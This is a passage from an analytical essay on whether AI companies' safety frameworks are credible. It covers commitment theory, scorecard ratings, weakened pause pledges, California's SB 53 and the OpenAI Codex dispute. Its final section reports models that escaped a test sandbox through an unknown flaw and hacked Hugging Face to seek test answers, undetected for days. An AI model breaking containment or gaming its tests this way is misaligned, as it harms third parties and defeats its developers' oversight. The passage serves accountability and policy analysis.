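They expected less from the rule that most EU countries adopted in 2013. It requires a "structurally balanced" budget, adjusted for the business cycle, and allows for "exceptional" circumstances. In a blog article for the LSE (2014), they predicted long debates over what counts as a violation, but accepted that governments may need this flexibility in a recession.

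Their model also implies that people who need to act together rely on a conspicuous signal more than its accuracy warrants, which is awkward for thresholds. Each investor combines a private estimate of the state's finances with the public signal that the rule provides. If the two are equally accurate, an investor who cared only about the finances would give them equal weight. One who cares equally about the finances and about what other investors do gives two-thirds of the weight to the public signal, because everyone else has seen it too. Similarly, outsiders might unite to condemn the invented company for releasing a model that scored 63, even if many of them suspected that leaked questions had inflated the score.

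### Promises about inflation that the public can observe

Monetary policy is a cleaner test of observability because a government can choose between two equally precise promises. To keep inflation low, it can promise to limit how fast its currency falls against a foreign one, or how fast the money supply grows. Anyone can look up the exchange rate, but money growth is harder to follow, and inflation is only a rough guide to it because prices also respond to events outside the government's control.

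*Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984) examines a central bank that relies on its own forecast of how much money people will want to hold. If inflation turns out high, the bank can blame an honest forecasting error, and the public cannot tell whether this is true. Outsiders are in much the same position when an AI company justifies a release by what its staff have seen in private.

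Some economists thought the exchange rate was the better basis for a promise because it is visible. Others agreed that it was easier to monitor but saw no convincing argument that this made it a more efficient way to gain credibility. Atkeson and Kehoe supplied that argument with a model in which people who conclude that the government has cheated expect high inflation from then on, which makes both the public and the government worse off.

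If the government has made a promise about the exchange rate, people see any deviation directly. The government keeps its word as long as its gain from surprise inflation, *b*, is no greater than its loss when the public stops trusting it, *L*. If it has promised to limit money growth, people can react only to inflation, and the best they can do is withdraw their trust whenever inflation exceeds a chosen cutoff. Cheating raises the chance of crossing the cutoff from *q* to *p*, which adds (*p* − *q*)*L* to the government's expected loss. The government therefore keeps its word if (*p* − *q*)*L* ≥ *b*, the same condition again.

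Suppose inflation averages zero if the government is honest and 2 percent if it cheats, and random shocks have a standard deviation of 2 points. With a cutoff of 1 percent, inflation exceeds the cutoff 69 percent of the time under a cheating government and 31 percent of the time under an honest one. So *L* has to be about 2.6 times *b*, whereas with an observable exchange rate it only has to equal *b*. Raising the cutoff to 2 percent reduces false alarms to 16 percent but catches only half the cheats.

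In the money-growth case, trust eventually breaks down even if the government never cheats. A shock pushes inflation over the cutoff, and inflation then stays high until another large shock ends the episode. The public can work out that the government had no incentive to cheat, but it has to react anyway, because if it always excused bad luck, nothing would deter the government from cheating. When the government commits to an exchange rate, which the public can observe, the threat of that reaction is enough to deter cheating, and the public doesn't have to carry it out.

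Late disclosure only partly solves the problem. Atkeson and Kehoe found that the exchange rate can keep its advantage even when people learn the true rate of money growth one period later, because until then they can respond only to a noisy signal. Outsiders face a similar delay when a company publishes its test results months after a release.

Their result compares instruments that control inflation equally well. A later version, *The Advantage of Transparency in Monetary Policy Instruments* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 2006), separates an instrument's tightness (how closely it is linked to inflation) from its transparency (how easily people can monitor it). Tightness is always desirable, but transparency is desirable only when the government cannot commit itself. For AI thresholds, tightness is how closely a test tracks the danger, so the theory does not show that a published score on a poor test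 is better than a less visible but more accurate measure.

Some monetary policy instruments are easy to observe and can also be made tight. Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007), in *On the Optimal Choice of a Monetary Policy Instrument*, ranked interest rates above money growth and exchange rates because interest rates have both advantages.

### Weak penalties, amended promises and reputation

If *L* is smaller than *b*, neither precise wording nor perfect access to the facts can make the promise worth keeping, because *p* − *q* cannot exceed 1. Bond investors have a reason to react because their own money is at risk. A business that buys access to an AI model bears very little of the risk that a stranger will use the model to make a weapon, and may prefer whichever supplier releases first. Even investors may not react if somebody else covers their losses, which is why Kelemen and Teo thought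 the EU's bailout fund weakened market discipline. If customers and investors are indifferent, the penalty has to come from employees, courts or regulators.

The condition is hardest to meet for pause commitments. Skipping 200 hours of testing may gain a company a few weeks of sales, but refusing to pause could save it from falling permanently behind its rivals. Outsiders would need to impose a much larger loss to outweigh that benefit.

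A company can also rewrite a promise before it falls due. If the invented company raises its limit from 60 to 80 one week before it releases the model that scored 63, it has not broken its promise. The original promise therefore constrains the company only if it would also lose at least *b* by amending it. Kydland and Prescott suggested making changes slow in all but emergencies, such as by having new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, too, buyers give up purchases today only because they expect the same classification of wrongs to apply long into the future. But a two-year delay would be hard to justify for AI thresholds, since the tests behind them can become useless much sooner.

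Precise wording helps somewhat when a company amends its commitment. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that a number has changed from 60 to 80, whereas a company that promised to keep risk "acceptable" can start accepting more risk without changing the wording. But the company will usually have a technical reason for the amendment, and sometimes a good one, so outsiders who wanted to avoid arguing about whether a risk was acceptable may end up arguing about whether the amendment was justified.

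Reputation can also make companies keep vague promises. Outsiders still have to notice breaches, because a company's reputation suffers only if they do. But reputation increases *L*, and a large enough *L* makes up for poor wording. In the earlier example, the precise promise holds once *L* reaches about $22 million and the vague one once it reaches $100 million, so wording changes the outcome only between those two figures. Atkeson and Kehoe similarly found that a promise about money growth works as well as one about the exchange rate if the government cares enough about the future. How much an AI company cares about the future depends on how long it expects to need other people's trust. A company that believes the next two years will decide which firm dominates the industry has less reason to protect its reputation for the years after that.

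Premise 1 is too strong because some promises are credible even if outsiders would never notice a breach. The company's leaders may want the safeguards anyway, in which case *b* is zero or negative. Or the company may have given up the power to break its word. In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, observability has no value when the government can bind itself. An AI company could try to bind itself by giving an independent body a veto over its releases. Outsiders would need evidence that the veto was real and that the company could not take it back, but they would not need to see every test score.

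## What scorecards find in the published frameworks

Few customers, legislators or employees will read a dozen safety frameworks and compare each with the version before it. Several groups of researchers do this for them and publish scorecards, which rate companies' safety commitments or conduct against fixed criteria. A scorecard that everyone trusted could give outsiders the shared verdict they need to punish a company together.

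Scorecards also test premise 2. Their raters are among the most careful readers these documents will have, so if they can't tell what would count as a breach, a journalist on a deadline probably can't either.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed ratings come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies. The March 2026 version uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores every company on every criterion, and each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, the raters' reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

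A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention, 10 percent for only acknowledging it, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent for increasingly thorough treatment. Raters deduct marks for discretionary language, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". They group the criteria into four dimensions and average the results. Anthropic, for example, scored 26 percent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing and evaluating them, 41 for treating them (through security, safeguards and monitoring) and 49 for governance, which gave it 34 percent overall.

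That was the highest score, followed by OpenAI's 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best passage on each criterion from its rivals. They report this score as 51 percent in their results section and 54 percent in their abstract. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because the lower one implies that no company beat OpenAI on any criterion for analysing risk, and several did. Either way, the best commitments companies have already published would together score about three times the median.

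Anthropic's leading score is based on version 2.2 of its policy, issued in May 2025. The company replaced that version with 3.0 in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed, so the score includes credit for a pause commitment that Anthropic has since removed.

The criteria describe what long-established dangerous industries do, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, so a score of 34 percent does not mean that a company has dealt with a third of the danger.

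All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they would accept. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say how likely such harm must be for it to hold a model back. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. By contrast, the study's glossary gives the example of a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. That limit is clear, but outsiders would still need a credible estimate of the probability to tell whether a company had respected it.

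Commitments to pause were also vague. No company scored above 50 percent for a clear policy of stopping when its safeguards fall short. xAI, one of four companies that reached 50, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Because xAI said only that it "may" do this, it would not break the commitment by leaving the system running. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them, and that current frameworks suit internal learning better than external accountability.

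### How a number disappears

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the SaferAI team was at work, which allowed the raters to compare old and new wording.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
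| Google DeepMind, its written arguments that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, telling law enforcement about a threat | It would notify them "immediately" | It "may notify" them |
| xAI, outside experts who attack its safeguards | A commitment to such tests | It "may" show outside experts unredacted documents |

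The "2x" that Google DeepMind deleted gave critics a figure to cite, although it was only an example and the word "substantially" already left room for judgement. Losing the baseline years may matter even more. If AI research advanced by one unit a year from 2020 to 2024 and by 1.5 units in 2025, a later pace of 2.4 units a year would be 2.4 times the old baseline but only 1.6 times the 2025 rate, and both are historical rates. OpenAI, by contrast, has kept a number for a similar threshold: one generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

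xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its text between February and August 2025. It also dropped specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. In July, between the two versions, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The timing invites suspicion, but it does not establish a motive, since a company can also drop a threshold because it chose it badly. The final text does contain numbers for other risks, including the limits on restricted questions and on dishonesty.

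Google DeepMind's earlier text was precise, so the change is easy to see, and Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for it. But deleting the number also spares the company later comparisons. If it had kept the number and raised it to three and then to four, critics could have reported two retreats. With "historical rates", it can relax its interpretation as often as it likes without changing the text. A company therefore has a reason to delete a precise threshold, and that reason is strongest when the company is about to reach it.

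Companies would gain little from this if outsiders punished the removal of a number as severely as a breach, but outsiders currently have trouble deciding whether to punish it at all. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI clearly justified its changes, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether a company had learned from experience or lowered its standards. A company's internal practice might even have improved while its public text got weaker. Stelling and colleagues suggested that companies publish change logs with reasons. Anthropic showed that such explanations are feasible when it published its reasoning at length alongside version 3.0.

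### Retreats from the pause commitment

Deleting a number changes when a commitment applies. Several companies have also changed what they will do once it applies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks. The staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, each deciding how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged the grades.

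Anthropic received a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still received a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic's original policy required a pause if its protections were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, but the company now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its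 framework.

A promise is harder to check when it depends on competitors. To know whether Anthropic should have paused, an observer must now find out how capable both Anthropic's and its rivals' models are and how well each company protects them. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Even so, Anthropic's grade went up from the C+ its framework had received in the previous winter's edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The later panel also considered a separate document that Anthropic had written to comply with new laws, which describes large-scale harm using figures such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This may explain some of the improvement. But anyone who followed only the grades would have concluded that Anthropic's commitments had grown stronger in the months when it dropped the most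 important one.

xAI's D is also informative. The institute's grading sheet records that xAI has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. Yet the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", because xAI had not specified who makes the decision, who audits it, or how a breach would affect deployment. They therefore placed a company with unusually exact numbers one step above two companies that have no framework at all.

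It is hard to know whether such grades influence the companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the survey was already affecting internal discussions and that more companies took part than at first. He has an interest in believing that the survey has influence. xAI, which had answered previous surveys, did not answer this one, and the four retreats happened while the institute was publishing grades about every six months.

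### Promises to the White House

The SaferAI scores and the institute's framework grades concern what companies have written. The evidence on what companies have done is better for an older set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that the US government obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report faults, and publish reports on what their models can do.

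Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13.

Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's:

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | White House score, Wang and colleagues |
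|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two rankings are close, with a rank correlation of about 0.86, where 1 means identical order. Companies that wrote fuller frameworks could also show more progress on their earlier promises. This is only weak evidence that good documents go with good conduct. A simpler explanation is that some companies publish more about everything. Both groups of raters reward disclosure, so an open company would do well in both studies even if it behaved no better than a secretive one.

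Secrecy caused the largest gap in the White House study, on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. But a zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. Outsiders couldn't tell from public evidence how well most companies guard their models, what they tell governments in private, or whether a company had changed its behaviour because of its promise.

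This limits what the study can show about whether companies keep the promises that outsiders can check. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, and few showed that they protected the weights. That pattern seems to fit premise 1, but raters who require public proof will always find less compliance where the facts are secret, and companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do.

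Rewards for reporting faults are a fairer test. Such a scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has little reason to hide it. The average score on this commitment was 34 percent, and eight of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those eight might reply that the commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones, and that they had not built any. Unless that is so, half the signatories neglected a promise that was fairly definite and easy to check, which suggests they expected little punishment.

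The White House wording also tested premise 2, because much of it was vague. For instance, companies had promised to "protect children". Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents people from detecting some child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment, because the wording included no rule for weighing the two.

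Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people who each awarded points at random to 53 percent of the combinations would agree about half the time, so 76 percent is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers named ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies had published. They developed more specific criteria as they went along, which helped them reach this level of agreement.

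Raters can therefore still score a vague promise, but they have to supply the missing precision. For the promise to empower "trust and safety teams", Wang and colleagues required evidence that the company had identified such a team and given it adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. A company that failed could object that it had never agreed to this test, an objection that a precise promise would have ruled out. Wang and colleagues advised governments to make commitments specific and, as a separate recommendation, to make them publicly verifiable.

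### Where raters disagree

SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent but gave Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at commitments in the frameworks, where Meta describes possible threats and its monitoring after release in more detail than Google DeepMind does. AI Lab Watch uses broader evidence, such as safety research and the reports companies publish with their models. Because the two sites rate different things, a customer comparing the companies' safety gets a different result from each.

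Stein-Perlman acknowledged this kind of problem in his post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site mainly as a collection of information. A reader asked what a score of 50 or 37 percent was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman defended the scores by saying that they convey real information and that he knew of no better design.

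The same rater can also give the same text different scores. OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet that appears to use SaferAI's criteria, gave OpenAI 50 percent for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. The March 2026 study gave it 75 percent. Anthropic's version 2.2, also unchanged between the two ratings, fell from 75 to 50 percent for its incident procedures. These changes partly cancel out in the governance averages, where Anthropic rose from 48 to 49 and OpenAI fell from 38 to 35. Still, if the score for an unchanged text can move by three points in one dimension, the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind means very little.

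Raters also have to judge which criterion a passage belongs to. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10 percent for measurable thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a 1 percent limit on successful attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Yet xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions, which it applies to models with their safeguards in place, looks like such a threshold, and another careful rater might have given it substantial credit.

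SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their rankings aren't fully independent. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and gave its reviewers evidence that SaferAI had collected, though the reviewers chose the grades. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far its reviewers disagreed.

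Raters may have their own leanings or interests. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third in its ranking. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their business customers add their own safety controls. A company with a poor grade can use such points to dispute it plausibly, even if the grade is right, and outsiders are then less likely to unite behind it.

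### Whether the scorecards assume that precision is good

SaferAI marks frameworks down for discretionary language because its raters think a framework should specify practices before risks appear, so that others can examine them. This is a reasonable purpose, but it means precise frameworks score well by design, so citing the scores as proof that precise frameworks are better would be circular.

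The method can also miss a lenient limit. If the invented company had set the trigger in its biology rule at 95 instead of 60, the rule would have been just as measurable but far more dangerous. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present and cannot detect a threshold that a company has set too high.

Anthropic, for instance, received full marks for specifying how often it tests its models, both in months and in growth of computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, received 90 percent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Companies earn these marks for stating an interval, regardless of whether three months is soon enough or whether they keep to it. Anthropic once missed its interval by three days.

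The bias towards precision has limits, however. Stelling and colleagues sometimes give credit for outside audits where a company has made no firm public commitment, reasoning that an auditor can check what the company actually does. xAI gave exact numbers but still scored only 16 percent overall and 5 percent for treating risks, because it described its safeguards and security in little detail.

A rubric from GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, gives precision a much smaller part. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators:

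- Effectiveness covers credibility, meaning evidence that the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and robustness against surprises.
- Adherence covers whether the commitments are feasible, whether staff have reasons to comply, and whether they have the power and resources to do so.
- Assurance covers transparency and scrutiny by outsiders.

The rubric lists precision under transparency, as one of four features of clear language. The rule with a limit of 95 could get a good grade for transparency and an F for credibility.

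The problem returns if raters average the grades. Suppose one framework scores 90 out of 100 for assurance and 10 for effectiveness, while another scores 50 for both. Both average 50, although the first would do little to prevent a disaster. Alaga and colleagues recommended against a single overall grade for this reason. For raters who must have one, they suggested multiplying the scores for the three categories. In the example, multiplying the two scores as fractions gives 0.09 for the first framework and 0.25 for the second. But credibility and robustness are hard to measure objectively, and few people have the expertise to grade them. Raters can check much more easily whether a framework contains a number, so designers who want consistent results will tend to produce a scorecard that favours precision, even if they do not favour it themselves.

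The scores are more reliable as descriptions of what the frameworks say. A reader who thinks flexible commitments are wiser can still accept that most companies write "may" where they could write "will", that none defines its risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify, and that Google DeepMind removed a number. To find out whether precision makes companies behave better, researchers would have to compare how companies treated their precise and vague promises, using internal evidence as well as what the companies chose to publish. Stelling and colleagues propose interviews and case studies to compare written commitments with practice.

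## What happens when outsiders allege a breach

Until 2026, no American law specifically required a company to follow its own safety framework, though a company that ignored its framework risked a poor grade and bad press. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) changed this when it took effect on 1 January. Within six weeks, outsiders accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. In November, the state sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, but not under SB 53.

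### What SB 53 adds

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the bill passed, describes the bill's main duties. They apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Each company must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The bill does not prescribe how strict or precise these explanations must be, so a company could promise "appropriate safeguards", satisfy the duty to publish, and leave the state with little to enforce.

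A company can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, a tenth of the maximum in an earlier version of the bill, and only the attorney general can sue. The hypothetical company stood to gain $10 million by skipping its outside tests, so it would not be deterred even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. An official finding that the company broke its promise could hurt it more than the fine, because customers and staff who had been unsure would all have the same answer.

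The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A statement does not count as misleading if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. In the committee's summary, this exemption covers only statements. If the invented company honestly misread its own rule, released the model that scored 63 and announced that it had complied, the exemption might protect the announcement but would not obviously excuse the release.

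Companies can still change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let the invented company raise its limit from 60 to 80, release the model a week later, and publish the new limit three weeks after that. But the company could not keep the change secret for long, or make it without giving a reason, as Google DeepMind and xAI largely did in 2025.

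Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve other authors, describes the thinking behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check what they claim. The state gets several kinds of material to check:

- When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.
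- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

Most of this consists of summaries that the company writes about itself. The company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later ask for a test score that a journalist never saw. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits before the bill passed. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They add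 that the state has yet to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. In effect, this meant OpenAI considered the model good enough at coding to help cause significant cyber harm, especially if someone automated it or used it at scale.

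Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project believed the model's "high" rating was enough to trigger this requirement, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

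OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said its models need these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

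The two sides agreed about the rating. OpenAI's defence was that the safeguards were unnecessary, so the outcome depended on two questions, one about the text and one about the model:

| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **The "high" rating alone triggers the safeguards** | Breach | Breach |
| **The rating triggers them only together with autonomy** | No breach | Breach |

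If the safeguards really were missing, OpenAI was in breach unless it was right in both of its arguments with The Midas Project.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording of the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so it had an interest in seeing the law enforced. The Midas Project added that OpenAI was responsible for clarifying any unclear wording and should have done so before the release.

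This last point is the strongest, whichever reading is right. OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that can break into computers but can't work for long without human direction has less opportunity to sabotage its developer than one that can work alone for days. OpenAI may well have meant this from the beginning. But it published the clarification together with the first model it affected, when the broader reading would have been inconvenient. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was explaining what it had always meant or changing the commitment to suit itself. Internal drafts might have shown which, but only OpenAI had those.

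Under an old rule of contract law, a judge may read a term that remains ambiguous against the party that wrote it, which is why insurers draft exclusions carefully. SB 53 has no comparable rule for companies' safety frameworks. Such a rule would give a company a reason to remove ambiguities early, because it could lose later disputes about them.

Better drafting would have settled what the text meant, but OpenAI and The Midas Project would still have disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to assess this. It relied on easier proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

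That reply is suggestive, but coming first on a benchmark only shows that a model is better than its rivals. Whether it is autonomous enough depends on how long "long-range" is, so two people could accept the same test result and still disagree if one had an afternoon's work in mind and the other a month's. The framework would also have to settle the burden of proof. Weak tests count against release if OpenAI must add safeguards unless it can rule out autonomy, but they make release easier if it must add safeguards only once it has found autonomy.

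The state gave no public answer at the time. A representative of the attorney general told Nolan the office was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The good-faith exemption would probably cover that statement if OpenAI's reading was reasonable.

The Midas Project could raise the matter so quickly because OpenAI had announced the rating and published a safety report. If OpenAI had kept the rating private, outsiders would have had much less evidence. The case therefore fits the amended version of premise 2 fairly well, since outsiders noticed a possible breach of an unclearly worded commitment but could not establish that it had occurred.

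### Missed dates and missing documents

Disputes are simpler when the promise is simpler. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and said it would release a revised version within three months, which made the deadline 10 May. xAI missed the deadline, and the Midas Project pointed this out within days.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and limits. In 2023 Google had promised the White House to publish such reports for significant new public models. Journalists were asking about the missing card by early April. When xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, also without a model card, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly within about a week. xAI's promise was looser than Google's because xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments, which contain a general pledge of public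 transparency.

| What was missing | Due | Outsiders objected after | Company published after |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's revised framework | 10 May 2025 | 3 days | 102 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | 25 March 2025, at release | 9 days | 22 days |
| Grok 4's model card | 9 July 2025, at release | About a week | 42 days |

The critics needed no inside access or technical skill, because anyone can check whether a web page exists. xAI's deadline, "within three months", needed no explanation. Google found some room for argument by calling the March release "experimental" and saying it would publish the card once the model was generally available. But the card appeared in April, about two months before general availability, which suggests that the criticism had some effect. The first card was short, and a fuller report came later.

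Few other consequences followed. In August 2025, sixty British legislators signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. No regulator fined either company, and no American regulator had a law written for doing so. Outsiders may have embarrassed the companies into publishing, but by then the models had been in use for weeks.

Under SB 53, a large developer that repeated these omissions would break the law. It must publish its report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, and the law defines deploying as making a model available to any third party for use. That definition has no obvious exception for "experimental" releases. The state can check compliance as easily as a journalist can, but a thin report may comply, because the law sets no standard for the quality of the summaries.

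Outsiders flagged a problem with GPT-5.3-Codex about as quickly as they flagged the missing documents. Everyone soon agreed that Google had released a model without a model card, but informed people who had read OpenAI's framework and safety report still disagreed about whether OpenAI had committed a breach. In this small set of cases, clear wording did little to help outsiders notice a problem sooner, but it greatly helped them agree on what they had found.

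### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The largest legal case so far concerns assurances that OpenAI gave about how it tests its models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, they had reasoned that the answers to their test might be there.

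Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. Legislators had narrowed parts of the definition to incidents that actually cause harm. The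 resulting definition was fairly precise, but it did not cover one of the most serious losses of control that any company had disclosed.

A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI first, in September, arguing that the company had "straightforwardly violated California law", as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026) reports. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI that month and sued on 16 November.

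The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage, and conducted its experiments under strict control with constant oversight. These are the state's paraphrases from the complaint's introduction, and some are more definite than others. "Robust" monitoring has no clear boundary. A sandbox meant to contain the models has failed if they get out, although a company might reply that it never guaranteed containment. "Constant" oversight is the most definite, since a gap of several days would contradict it.

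The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. That sounds close to an accusation under SB 53. But the claims that Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, lists from the complaint do not include one under that law. They rest on two much older and broader parts of California law:

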